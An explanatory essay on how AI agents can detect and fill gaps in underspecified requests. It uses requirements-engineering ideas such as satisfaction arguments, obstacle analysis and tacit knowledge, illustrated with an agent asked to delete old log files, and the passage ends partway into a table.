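# How agents can recover the unstated assumptions behind an underspecified request

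## What a request leaves unsaid

An underspecified request omits information needed to do what the requester wants, or states it ambiguously. For example, suppose an administrator tells an AI agent that can run commands on one of his company's servers to "delete the old log files to free up space." Log files are records that programs keep of their own activity, and they pile up until someone removes them. A colleague who had shared the administrator's office for five years would probably do the job correctly without further instructions, but an agent or a new contractor might delete the only record of last month's outage.

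Requirements engineers, who work out what software should do before anyone builds it, have studied this problem between clients and software analysts for decades. More recently, AI researchers have been testing how language-model agents handle it.

The administrator takes at least five things for granted:

- Nobody still reads the files. No colleague is using them to trace a fault, and no billing program goes through them at the end of the month.
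- Copies exist somewhere else, in case someone turns out to need one.
- No law, contract or company policy requires the company to keep them.
- "Old" means past some age, which he has in mind and has not given.
- This is the right server, the one that is short of space.

He also assumes that log files are filling the disk, and the list of his assumptions could go on. Jackson (1997) observes in *The meaning of requirements* that an unbounded number of considerations may bear on any statement about the physical world. So if a request counted as underspecified whenever it left something out, every request would be underspecified.

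*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives a more usable definition, in which a request is underspecified when its words and the available context together do not settle which actions the user intended. The administrator's sentence may well be enough on a server with one log directory, nightly backups and a written rule that logs are deleted after 90 days, but it is underspecified on a server with none of these. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to running software systems and lists what an instruction can leave unstated: the operation, its object or its scope. The administrator's operation is clear enough (delete), but several sets of files could be the object, and he sets no limit on how far the agent may go.

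Agents sometimes make mistakes even when a request leaves nothing out. In an example she and her colleagues give, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel $30 instead.

### Ambiguous and missing information

The word "old" in the request is ambiguous because it could mean older than a week, older than a quarter or from before the last upgrade. The rule about keeping records isn't mentioned at all. A careful reader can notice a vague word and question it, but nothing in the request would lead them to ask about an omitted rule. If "old" were also omitted, the request would be "Delete the log files to free up space", which reads like a complete instruction but covers many more files.

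Researchers define "underspecification" differently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for missing information and treats semantic ambiguity as a separate case. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both, which is more convenient when a single short request contains gaps of each kind.

Huang and colleagues also classify gaps by whether the information concerns the task's goal, context or constraints. The goal is the intended final state, including what the agent must deliver and what counts as finished. The context covers the things the task refers to, its inputs, and the operational knowledge needed to carry it out. Constraints are limits on how the agent may do the task: permitted actions, access and approval rules, and anything it must preserve. Each type of information can be ambiguous or missing, which gives six kinds of gap. With one phrase added,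 the log request has all six.

| | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Free up space" fits one gigabyte or five hundred | Whether he wants a list of the deleted files |
| Context | "Old log files" fits several sets of files | Which server he means; whether copies exist; whether anyone still reads the files |
| Constraint | "But leave anything important", had he added it | Any duty to keep records; whether the agent may touch other teams' files |

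Pu and colleagues use four categories instead, because they separate inputs (which dataset, which database) from the rest of the context. They also count undefined thresholds as constraints, such as what makes a customer "top" in "List top customers". Under that rule, the age limit behind "old" would move down a row in the table. The choice of division matters little as long as the reader remembers that the categories describe what a piece of information does in the task, not where to find it. A constraint may appear in the user's message, a tool's description or a tool's output.

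### Facts, preferences and permissions

Requirements engineers sort the same material differently, by whether a statement describes the world as it is or as someone would like it to be. In Jackson's usage, a requirement is a condition that someone wants to hold in the world, such as the server having enough free space to keep running. A specification, such as "delete every file unchanged for 90 days in a named directory", describes what the program or agent itself will do, in enough detail that whoever carries it out needs no further knowledge of the setting. An environment assumption, also called a domain assumption, is a statement about the world outside the program that must be true for the specified behavior to achieve the requirement.

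*Requirements Engineering*, a handbook chapter by Bennaceur, Tun and colleagues (2019), uses a library to illustrate the difference between a requirement and an environment assumption. The rule that a reader may borrow up to ten books at a time is a requirement, while the belief that readers always return their loans on time is an optimistic assumption about the environment.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of course definitions taken from a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, defines factual statements of this kind as describing the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. Three of the administrator's five assumptions fit this definition. Whether anyone reads the logs, whether copies exist and whether this is the server with the full disk are all matters of fact before the agent does anything. The age he means by "old" is a preference,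 which the agent can't learn by examining the disk. The remaining assumption is that the agent has permission to delete the files, which the administrator may not have the authority to give.

The duty to keep records is harder to classify. An agent can check whether a retention policy exists, as it would check any other fact, but the policy's content is a prohibition. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, count regulations and business rules as part of an analyst's knowledge of the domain, along with its physical objects and everyday operations. On that view, a permission is another fact about the setting. A preference can also become such a fact. If the administrator once set a clean-up program to discard logs after 90 days, his idea of "old" is recorded in a configuration file that an agent can read, though it may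 be out of date.

The boundary between machine and environment also depends on the task. Jackson treats it as relative, since it separates what someone is building from what is already given. For an agent that only deletes, "copies exist" is an assumption about the environment. If the agent makes the copies first, it has to make that statement true itself and no longer depends on anyone else's backups.

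### Analysts and agents

Nuseibeh and Easterbrook's survey *Requirements Engineering* defines a stakeholder as a person or organisation that stands to gain or lose from a system's success or failure. This definition covers more than the people who make requests. In the log example, it includes the engineer tracing the fault and the auditor who will want the records next spring, neither of whom was there when the administrator typed his instruction.

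An analyst finds out what stakeholders need and what is true of their setting. This work is called elicitation. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook explain that the field prefers this word to "capture", which would suggest that requirements can be collected just by asking the right questions. Analysts do ask questions, mostly in interviews, but they also read existing documents, watch people work and show them prototypes to see what they object to.

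Much of what analysts are after is tacit knowledge, which Ferrari and colleagues define as knowledge that a customer has but does not pass to the analyst, for whatever reason. *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) takes its title from the category missing from Donald Rumsfeld's list of knowns and unknowns. As Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, conversation would be unbearably slow without tacit knowledge, so relying on it is not a sign of carelessness. It causes trouble when one side relies on an understanding that the other does not share.

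A language-model agent consists of a language model, which generates text, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs its actions. The model proposes a step, such as a command or a change to a file, and the harness executes it and returns the result. The model then proposes another step, asks the user a question or declares the task finished. Claude Code and Codex, which write software and operate computer systems, are well-known agents. The harness also determines how much a person sees before the agent acts. Ji and colleagues describe settings that range from confirming every action, through automatically approving low-risk edits, to full autonomy.

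Requirements engineers met the problem of unstated assumptions first because programmers were the first people who had to turn ordinary requests into instructions for something with no background knowledge. According to Bennaceur and colleagues, many organisations built their own software from the 1960s to about the 1980s, often late and over budget, and its users did not necessarily like it. They quote Fred Brooks, who judged that the hardest single part of building a software system was deciding precisely what to build. An agent faces the same difficulty, but its situation differs from an analyst's. An analyst typically produces a document that stakeholders can read and dispute before anyone builds anything, whereas an agent may delete the files seconds after it receives the request. However, the agent can often examine the disk itself, where an analyst might have had to rely on somebody's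 description. The agent may also have no one to ask, because the administrator has gone home or the harness provides no way to ask him.

### Four things to do about a gap

Refusing or postponing a task leaves the gaps in the request unfilled. To make progress on the log files, an agent has four options, and it can choose a different one for each gap.

The agent can inspect the environment. File dates, disk usage, the backup job's history and a policy on the company's internal website might together settle most of the administrator's list. Inspection takes time and computing power but none of his attention. It works only for facts that have left a trace, and the absence of a trace can mislead. An engineer may still want a file on Monday even if no program has it open now. An agent that searches for a retention policy and finds none has learned little, particularly if it could search only half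 the places where one might be.

An agent can ask the user a clarification question, which is a request for information that the task needs. Huang and colleagues count requests for permission as clarification questions, but not an agent's checks on its own work. Asking is the obvious way to learn a preference, but it has drawbacks, which are worse when the user has handed over a long task in order to stop thinking about it. Pu and colleagues list the interruption itself, the delay while the work waits for a reply, and the loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much. The user may also not know the answer. For example, an administrator who has never heard of the retention policy might sincerely say that there isn't one.

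An agent can state an assumption and proceed. In an example from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant sets out its plan, mentions that it will assume non-stop flights, and invites corrections before it books anything. A stated assumption is more useful if the user can still act on it. "I took old to mean more than 90 days" is useful before the agent deletes any files, or afterwards if the agent has instead moved them to another disk, which frees the space just as well. If the agent has permanently deleted them, the user learns of the assumption too late to correct it. In another Model Spec example, the assistant offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, so that the user can recover any that turn out to matter.

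The agent can also assume silently, filling the gap and acting without telling the user. Users generally want this for small matters. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person and to avoid asking them trivial questions. But if the agent guesses wrong about something important, the administrator won't know to correct it until somebody looks for a missing file. The agent may not even realize that it has made an assumption. Requirements engineers use the term "subconscious disambiguation" for cases where an analyst settles on the wrong reading of a customer's words without noticing that there was another one. Similarly, an agent that takes "old" to mean 30 days may never have represented the word as a choice, so it would have no assumption to report.

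## How a missing assumption breaks a correct plan

An agent that has assumed something without noticing can carry out its plan perfectly and still leave the user worse off. Requirements engineers explain how this happens with a framework that Zave and Jackson set out in their 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. Zave sums up the paper by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters in requirements. The core of the framework is a test of whether the work of specifying something is adequate:

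W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement and W is the set of environment assumptions. S is the specification, which covers only what the machine does at its boundary with the environment. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so R follows from W and S by logic alone. Instead of W, Jackson writes E, for environment, and the course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) use D, for domain knowledge.

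Jackson insists that R must follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If the deduction works only for a reader who knows how backups work, that knowledge belongs in W. The statements must also be consistent with one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. Cox, Hall and Rapanotti (2005), in *A roadmap of problem frames research*, restate the paper's other conditions informally. R must express everything the customer wants, and people must have checked both R and W against the world. S must not mention anything the machine has no part in, or refer to the future.

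### What is true and what someone wants

Jackson uses the indicative mood for statements of fact (W) and the optative mood for wishes (R and S). In *From Worlds to Machines*, a tribute to Jackson, van Lamsweerde explains that this distinction matters in practice because people can negotiate or weaken what they want, but they can't negotiate a fact.

Van Lamsweerde also sorts assumptions about the environment by type. Laws of nature always hold. Hypotheses, such as the belief that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, could turn out false. Expectations describe how people will behave, which the machine can't enforce. Expectations are easy to mistake for facts. For example, "The backups run every night" might describe what the backup program does, or only what somebody once told it to do.

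A machine can satisfy S without satisfying R, because S covers only the boundary and the person who wanted the machine usually cares about something beyond it. Jackson's example is a lift. The control program can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, but passengers care about where the car stops. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. A program that switches the motor off when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car rise 12 inches instead of 8, the same program will stop it almost 4 inches too high, although it still meets its specification.

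### The log files, line by line

The administrator from the log-file example typed only that he wanted space, but suppose he would agree to both of these requirements:

- R1: The server that is running short has at least 20 gigabytes free.
- R2: Anyone who needs an old log record, or has a right to see it, can still get it.

The agent settles on a plan:

- S: On the server where the agent is working, delete every file in the log directory that has not changed for 90 days.

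S mentions neither free space nor anybody's need for records, so the argument from S to the requirements needs some facts about the company's systems:

- W1: The server where the agent is working is the one running short.
- W2: The files that S covers occupy at least 20 gigabytes, and deleting them releases that space.
- W3: Every one of those files has a copy on the backup system.
- W4: The backup system will keep the copies for as long as anyone may need them, and people who need a copy can get one.

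By S, the files disappear from the server where the agent is working. By W1, that server is the one running short of space, and by W2, the deletion frees at least 20 gigabytes, so R1 holds. The only records missing from the server are those in the deleted files. By W3, a copy of each record still exists, and by W4, anyone who needs the copy can get it, so R2 also holds.

Without W3, the assumption that copies exist, R1 still follows because its part of the argument doesn't use the copies. R2 no longer follows, because although we can still identify the records missing from the server, nothing connects a deleted file to a surviving record. W4 doesn't help, since it concerns how long copies last and there may not be any.

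A plan can still work despite a gap in the argument. If copies exist, R2 holds by luck. But if the backup job has been skipping the log directory since March, the records the auditor will want next spring are gone. In both cases, the agent runs the same command, gets no error, and truthfully reports that it has freed the space.

If W1 had been false instead, the agent would have freed 20 gigabytes on a server that already had plenty of free space. People would notice that mistake fairly soon because the full server would keep running out of space, whereas a missing backup causes no symptoms until someone needs it.

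The assumption about copies can also be true when the agent checks it and false a day later. Jackson points out that W has to describe the environment as it will be with the machine in operation, which may differ from how it was before. Some backup systems mirror a server, so they remove their copy of a file after the original is deleted. An agent that checked such a system before deleting anything would find every copy, but the system would remove those copies after the agent deleted the originals.

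### The handbrake and the air conditioner

Requirements engineers call a deduction of this kind a satisfaction argument. Van Lamsweerde gives a short one for a car whose software releases the handbrake automatically. The software can read a variable called motor.Regime and set another called handBrakeCtrl, but it can't observe whether the driver wants to set off.

- Requirement: if the engine speeds up, the handbrake comes off.
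- Specification: if motor.Regime is "up", then handBrakeCtrl is "off".
- Sensor assumption: motor.Regime is "up" exactly when the engine is speeding up.
- Brake assumption: handBrakeCtrl is "off" exactly when the handbrake is off.

The proof makes two substitutions in the specification. The sensor assumption lets us replace the condition on motor.Regime with "the engine speeds up", and the brake assumption lets us replace the condition on handBrakeCtrl with "the handbrake comes off". The specification then matches the requirement word for word.

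Drivers want the handbrake to be off exactly when they want to start, not whenever the engine speeds up. Van Lamsweerde therefore extends the argument to this higher goal. The extended argument needs two more assumptions: that the engine speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator, and that the driver presses the accelerator exactly when she wants to start.

But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner switches on, so on a hot day the handbrake can come off with nobody's foot on the pedal. This can happen even though the sensor, the software and the brake all work and the requirement holds as written. The false assumption is that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the pedal, and it appears nowhere in the argument that connects the software to the requirement.

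Van Lamsweerde suggests two repairs. The designers could make an exception for the air conditioner, or they could replace the engine-speed trigger with a button or voice command. The second repair would also work if something else made the engine speed up. He remarks that air conditioning seems totally unrelated to handbrake control. An analyst who considered only brakes would have had no reason to look at it.

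### Obstacle analysis

Engineers can search for such failures before they build anything. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000) describes a procedure for this called obstacle analysis. An obstacle is a condition that, together with known facts about the setting, makes a goal or an assumption false. It must also be consistent with those facts, which rules out conditions that can't happen.

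The engineer first negates the statement, then asks what could make the negation true. The most systematic way to answer is to list the conditions that must hold for the original statement to be true and negate each one. Van Lamsweerde and Letier apply this to the expectation that people who know about a convenient meeting will attend it. For someone to attend, the meeting must take place, its date must still suit them when the day comes, and they must have the right date in mind. So the obstacles include a meeting that the organizers postpone indefinitely, a last-minute problem, and a participant who has the wrong date in mind. The engineer can break each of these down further, until the causes are specific enough to assess and address.

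Engineers who would rather not write out the logic can use checklists of possible obstacles. Whoever acts on a piece of information may not have it, may get it too late, or may have an outdated version. They may also confuse its units, or confuse one thing with another of the same kind, as an agent would if it cleaned up the wrong server. Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that the checklists are less accurate than the formal method and don't guarantee that engineers will find every obstacle.

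Once the engineer has found an obstacle, the next step is to see whether R would fail and, if so, to change the plan. The options include preventing the obstacle, giving the job to someone else, reaching the goal by another route, softening the consequences and, for minor obstacles, doing nothing. An agent with a request in front of it can usually add a check, a question or a safer action. Applied to the log files, the analysis might produce this:

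| Assumption | What could make it false | Effect on R | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the server running short | Another server has a similar name | R1 fails | Check disk usage before deleting |
| Deleting the files releases enough space | A running program holds a file open, and Linux doesn't release its space until the program closes it | R1 may fail | Check for open files |
| Every file has a copy | The backup job skips the directory, or mirrors deletions | R2 may fail | Read the job's settings and restore one file as a test |
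| The copies last long enough | The backup system discards copies after 30 days | R2 may fail | Ask whoever is responsible for records |
| The server's clock is right | The clock is an hour slow | Neither fails | None |

The clock's accuracy wasn't among the original four assumptions. An agent that questioned it could spend time establishing each file's exact age, but the test against R shows that this is unnecessary, because an hour's error would only change what happens to a few files close to the 90-day limit.

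A safer action can deal with several obstacles at once. If the agent moves the files to another disk, R2 no longer depends on what the backup system does, but the plan now assumes that the other disk has room and that nobody is about to wipe it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier therefore analyze each new goal the same way, and stop when the remaining obstacles are acceptable.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried the method on the London Ambulance Service's dispatching system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry's report, then derived obstacles to the goals that individual people, devices or programs had to achieve. These obstacles covered the problems that occurred during the two failures, as well as many that could have occurred but didn't. This is good evidence that the method can describe how a real system fails, but weaker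 evidence that engineers would have found the same obstacles in advance, because van Lamsweerde and Letier already had the inquiry's account of the failures.

### A list with no natural end

Obstacle analysis starts from a list of assumptions, and nobody can write a complete one. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His paper *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of someone who wants to cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Anyone can think of another condition, however many a rule for using the boat already includes.

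McCarthy imagines giving a man the well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. The man proposes walking to a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't exclude. When the exasperated questioner rules out bridges, the man suggests a helicopter. When the questioner gives up and tells him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

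McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to a conclusion. The reasoner assumes that the boat will get across unless the known facts imply that something will stop it. A new fact, such as "the boat has a leak", can cancel that conclusion. The entailment W, S ⊢ R can't be cancelled this way, because in ordinary logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. An agent that learns that the backup job skips the log directory still has a valid argument for R2, but it now knows that the premise W3 is false.

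By convention, the poser and the solver of a puzzle both assume that nothing unmentioned will interfere. McCarthy grants that a person on a real riverbank would treat this only as a hypothesis, and that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on its plan. Even then, as Thielscher observes in *The Qualification Problem*, no agent can be certain that an action will succeed, so agents in the real world must also explain and recover from unexpected failures.

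The usual practical answer to the qualification problem is to consider only assumptions whose failure would matter. Godfrey and colleagues use a traffic light as an example. The specification, S, guarantees that crossing directions never show green together, and the requirement, R, is that crossing traffic doesn't collide. S achieves R only if drivers obey the law and their cars work. The light also needs electricity. Godfrey and colleagues would ignore power cuts where they are rare, but where they are common, the specification might add a battery to flash red lights in every direction. Engineers decide such cases by considering how likely an assumption is to fail and how serious the failure would be.

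This reply is sensible, but it works only for assumptions that someone has thought of. McCarthy made a similar point against trying to solve his problem with probabilities. He argued that we settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before the odd possibilities occur to us, so we usually have no probabilities to weigh. Van Lamsweerde rates the air conditioner's effect on the handbrake as critical, and as very likely on hot summer days, so an engineer who had considered it would hardly have dismissed it as too improbable.

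Designers can partly protect themselves against what they haven't thought of by choosing an S that depends less on W. Godfrey and colleagues suggest, not very seriously, steel walls that pop up when the light turns red, so that the design wouldn't have to assume drivers obey the law, though it would still have to assume the walls have electricity. Moving the log files instead of deleting them is an easier way to apply the same idea, and it helps even if the agent never thought of the reason somebody needs them.

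### When R is missing too

Whether an assumption matters depends on the requirements, R, and the administrator stated at most half of his. If R consists only of R1, the requirement for free space, then W1 and W2 complete the argument and the copies are irrelevant. An agent that tested the assumption "every file has a copy" would find that R holds with or without copies. It would then delete files that had no copy, and the administrator would be furious even though the argument was valid.

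The framework assigns this problem to the people who write R. R must express all of the customer's desires, but Cox and colleagues acknowledge that an informal check of this is the most anyone can achieve. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend asking why someone wants a thing to find the goal behind it. That would reveal that the administrator wants space so that the server keeps running, and perhaps that a bigger disk would also suit him. It might not reveal R2, because he expects the records to stay available while he deletes files, but that isn't his reason for deleting them.

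Asking what could go wrong has a better chance of working. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde write in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* that requirements often go missing because people fail to anticipate what could go wrong with an over-ideal system. If the agent tells the administrator that no copies of these files exist, he may realize for the first time that he minds. This works only if a person sees the obstacle, because an agent that privately compares it with an incomplete R will discard it.

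Suppose, finally, that the agent knows about R2 and notices that it doesn't follow. The agent can't tell from that alone what to do. Godfrey and colleagues list three possible reasons a proof fails: the requirement is wrong or unreasonable, the system doesn't do enough, or the engineers aren't assuming enough about the environment. In the log example, perhaps nobody needs records that old, or the agent should make copies before it deletes anything, or copies already exist and the agent doesn't know about them.

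Many different premises would also make the argument valid, such as "every file has a usable copy", "nobody will ever need these records", or "all of this information is also in a database that anyone entitled to it can search". Logic gives no reason to prefer the true one. An agent can always complete its proof by adding whatever premise it lacks.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier run into the same limit in an example based on an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. The plane's braking logic may have relied on the assumption that a plane moving along the runway has its wheels turning. That assumption fails if the wheels are not out, if they are blocked, or if the plane is aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). These three obstacles form a complete set only if the engineer also knows that a moving plane's wheels always turn when none of them is present. The method derives the aquaplaning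 obstacle from the fact that wheels don't turn during aquaplaning, so an engineer who had never heard of aquaplaning would have had to learn that fact from somebody else.

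## Why people do not say what they assume

Often somebody knows the missing fact. The administrator could have told the agent in one sentence that a colleague is using last month's logs to trace a fault. Philosophers, economists and requirements engineers have tried to explain why people leave such facts out. The reason matters because it affects whether asking the administrator would help.

### Common ground

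The simplest explanation is that the administrator thinks the agent already knows what he is assuming. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of conversation, the common ground is the set of propositions that everyone present treats as true and knows that the others treat as true. To assert something is to propose adding it to this set. Asserting something already in the set adds nothing and may confuse people. If the administrator told his office-mate of five years that the company has backups, she would wonder whether something had happened to them.

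The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe how people keep their common ground up to date. Speakers look for signs that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, such as a nod or a sensible reply, and explain further if they don't get one. Someone typing a request has few chances to do this. If the agent starts work immediately, the administrator sees no sign of what it has understood until some of the files are gone. He may also assume it knows more than it does, because an agent that writes fluently about Linux servers can sound as though it knows this one. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, describe the same situation between analysts and stakeholders, who each work from assumptions about what the other knows.

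If this is the whole explanation, a question should work well, because the administrator knows the fact, can put it into words and has no reason to hide it. But the question must show him what the agent doesn't know. "Is anyone still using these files?" would probably get the answer at once. "Is there anything else I should know?" might not, because he still believes the agent knows about his colleague. Stating an assumption could also work. If the agent says it will delete last month's logs because nobody needs them, he will object.

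### Knowing more than one can tell

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote that "we know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that we can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Similarly, an experienced administrator might see which files on a list would cause trouble if deleted, yet give a poor answer when asked for the rule. He might even state a rule that he doesn't follow. An agent would learn more by showing him the list and asking him to mark the files to keep.

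Zappavigna (2007) disputes Polanyi's claim in a doctoral thesis on interviewing. She argues that it relies on a weak model of language, because people use grammatical patterns without noticing and so express things they aren't aware of telling. She piloted an interview method that targets these patterns. An interviewer using a similar approach might notice that "the logs get backed up" leaves out who or what backs them up, and ask about it. If Zappavigna is right, questions can draw out some of what people can't volunteer, but the interviewer has to pay attention to how they phrase their answers.

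The word "tacit" covers several different situations, which Gervasi and colleagues separate in their framework. They start from a unit of knowledge, such as a fact, a belief, a wish or a rule of reasoning, and describe it by four properties. "Expressible" and "relevant" have more or less their everyday meanings:

- Expressible: the person who has the knowledge could put it into words.
- Articulated: that person has actually expressed it, in speech or in a document.
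- Accessible: a given person, such as the analyst, can use it in reasoning, acting or deciding.
- Relevant: it bears on the system or task in question.

Knowledge can be articulated without being accessible to the listener. Ferrari and colleagues, who adapted an earlier framework to interviews, describe an art historian who said he attributes paintings by "connoisseurship", which means comparing them with an artist's earlier work. The analyst interviewing him didn't know the word, so the knowledge was not yet accessible. To become accessible, it must be interpretable, meaning the analyst can give the words a meaning, and acceptable, meaning that this meaning fits what he already believes about the project. An unfamiliar word is not interpretable, so the analyst notices and asks. A familiar word that he misreads can meet both conditions, so nobody asks about it. When the analyst does notice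 an ambiguity, Ferrari and colleagues find that it often leads to tacit knowledge.

Asking people what they know helps most when they could put it into words but have not yet done so. If someone wrote down a retention policy years ago in a file that the agent has no permission to open, the agent needs access to the file more than it needs a conversation.

### The cost of saying everything

Even a person who could state all his assumptions would be unwise to try. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews what economists and lawyers have learned about why contracts leave things out. It compares contracts with reward functions, the numerical scores that designers use to train some AI systems, but much of the comparison also applies to typed instructions. In one example, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The deal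 looks complete, but neither side means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas or that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

People who write contracts may not foresee a circumstance, or may decide that working out terms for it would cost more than it is worth. They may omit a condition because no court could check whether it had occurred. Sometimes they plan to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court to fill the gap if a dispute arises. A party may also keep quiet about a possibility because raising it would reveal valuable information.

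How the administrator responds to a clarifying question depends on which of these reasons applies. If he was saving himself effort, he can answer, but the question makes him do the work he was trying to avoid. If he meant to settle the details later, he will expect a question, and the agent can ask a better one once it has looked at the disk and can tell him that most of the old files belong to the billing system. If the circumstance never occurred to him, he has no answer ready, though he may form a preference once the agent describes the situation.

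People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply implied terms, obligations that the parties never wrote down but that their community would read into the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot will knock it over. A human worker with the equivalent contract will walk around the vase, because she takes the contract to include a penalty for breaking things. She would not think it obliges her to finish the job after her employer had locked her out. Her employer can predict both readings, so he doesn't need to mention vases when he hires her.

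An agent that could reason this way would not have to ask the administrator whether he minds losing the only record of an outage. But the right implied term depends on the circumstances. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine one case in which the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase, and another in which the vase is sacred to those patients. They therefore want AI systems that can consult the norms of the setting they are in, rather than systems with one community's norms built in.

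Implied terms also fill only some kinds of gap. An agent can use custom to infer a requirement that the administrator left out, such as R2 (people who need old records can still get them), but not to learn facts about the system, such as whether the backup job has been skipping the log directory since March.

### Unknown knowns

Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh use "unknown known" for something that a customer knows and withholds from the analyst, and they count accidental withholding as well as deliberate. They give four reasons, which are easy to imagine in the administrator's case:

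- He sees some advantage in keeping quiet, perhaps because he filled the disk himself.
- He doesn't realize that the information is valuable. His colleague's search for a fault seems to have nothing to do with disk space.
- He tries to explain and can't, as with the files that merely look important to him.
- He doesn't know that he has the knowledge. He may always have waited until after the month-end billing run to delete logs, without ever thinking of this as a rule.

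*Essays on Information Elicitation for Decision Making in Systems Engineering* (2016) adds that people may not be committed to the project of the person questioning them. People who aren't committed may well give short answers to direct questions.

The last reason is that people can rely on knowledge without being aware of it. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2012), in *Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements*, explain this with default rules, which allow conclusions that new facts can cancel. In their example, an employee chooses transport companies for fragile goods, and an engineer has to build software that chooses as she does. She wants punctual companies. She doesn't know whether Planes&Co is punctual, but it owns its vehicles, and she assumes that such companies are punctual unless she has heard otherwise. If she tells the engineer only that punctuality matters, the software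 will lack the rule she uses to judge it.

Her rule also has limits she has never stated. She might apply it only to firms that fly, to firms in Europe, or to firms whose vehicles are less than about three years old. Burnay and colleagues offer engineers a checklist for finding such limits. Its questions cover the things involved, the rules that apply to them, their place and time, their purposes, their relationships and the level of detail.

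They tested the checklist on 260 students, who read that trains and boats each have their own infrastructure, that transport of this kind is usually reliable, and that trains have recently been arriving late with damaged goods. The students had to judge whether a company could still trust boats. By the default rule it could, since the bad news concerned only trains. In one group 79% gave this answer, but only 9% did when the story added that trains and boats work in very similar ways. The exact figures deserve little weight, because between 33% and 79% gave the default answer to the original story across six groups. Still, one extra fact can plausibly overturn an assumption that a person has never examined. It is therefore useful to ask her "When would that be wrong?", since "What do you want?" is likely to get only her conclusion.

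### Topics that stakeholders leave out

These explanations would be more useful if analysts knew which subjects people tend to omit. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014), in *What stakeholders will or will not say*, drew up 30 topics from interviews with requirements professionals. They then surveyed business people about how likely they would be to share information on each topic spontaneously, and repeated the exercise with students who were thinking about social network sites. Burnay and Snoeck (2017), in *Trust in Requirements Elicitation*, list the six topics at each end of the range:

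| Most likely to come up unprompted | Least likely to come up unprompted |
|---|---|
| Why the company needs the new system | How much power its users have in the hierarchy |
| The company's financial and IT strategy | Relationships between users |
| Who will use the system | Best practices in the customer's business |
| The company's departments and teams | Laws and standards that apply to the business |
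| Where people will need access to the system | How the company will measure the system's success |
| The company's history | Specific facts about the customer |

The administrator's request follows the same pattern. He says he wants to free up space, but doesn't mention any legal duty to keep records or how much space he needs.

The survey in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (2024) asked people whether they would mention a given topic during an interview with a business analyst. Their answers show what they expect to say, which may differ from what they do say. Reading the question also reminds them of the topic. A manager could sincerely answer that she would mention data protection law, then not think of it during an hour-long interview. The survey may therefore overstate how much people volunteer. The paper also calls the results inconclusive, though more experienced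 users tended to mention information more often. Since the 30 topics came from professionals, they can't include anything that professionals haven't learned to ask about.

According to *An Exploratory Study of Topic Importance in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner, 2014), information stays hidden only when the stakeholder doesn't consider it important and the analyst mentions neither the information nor a related topic. The analyst can make the second condition less likely by preparing questions on the topics in the right-hand column.

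Direct questions would achieve less if people were silent because they distrust the analyst. Burnay and Snoeck asked 22 stakeholders from two Belgian organisations how much trust they would need before discussing each of the twelve topics, on a scale from −3 (total mistrust) to +3 (total trust). The average was zero or below for nine topics. The stakeholders would discuss the laws that apply to their business even with an analyst they trusted relatively little. Reluctance is therefore a poor explanation for their silence about laws, and a direct question ought to work if they know the answer. They would need more trust to discuss measures of success and relationships between workers. They would also need more trust to discuss financial and IT strategy, even though people expect to bring those up themselves. These results are suggestive at most, because the study was small and the analysts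 were imaginary.

### Which gaps a question can fill

Sutcliffe and Sawyer sort requirements knowledge into a grid of knowns and unknowns. Known knowns are already out in the open. A known unknown is a gap that the analyst is aware of, such as what the administrator means by "old". His colleague's use of the files is an unknown known, since he knows about it and the agent doesn't suspect it. If the backup job has been failing and nobody has noticed, that is an unknown unknown. For the three kinds that still need finding out, Sutcliffe and Sawyer assess what each of six techniques can do, or what its success depends on:

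| Technique | Known unknowns | Unknown knowns | Unknown unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
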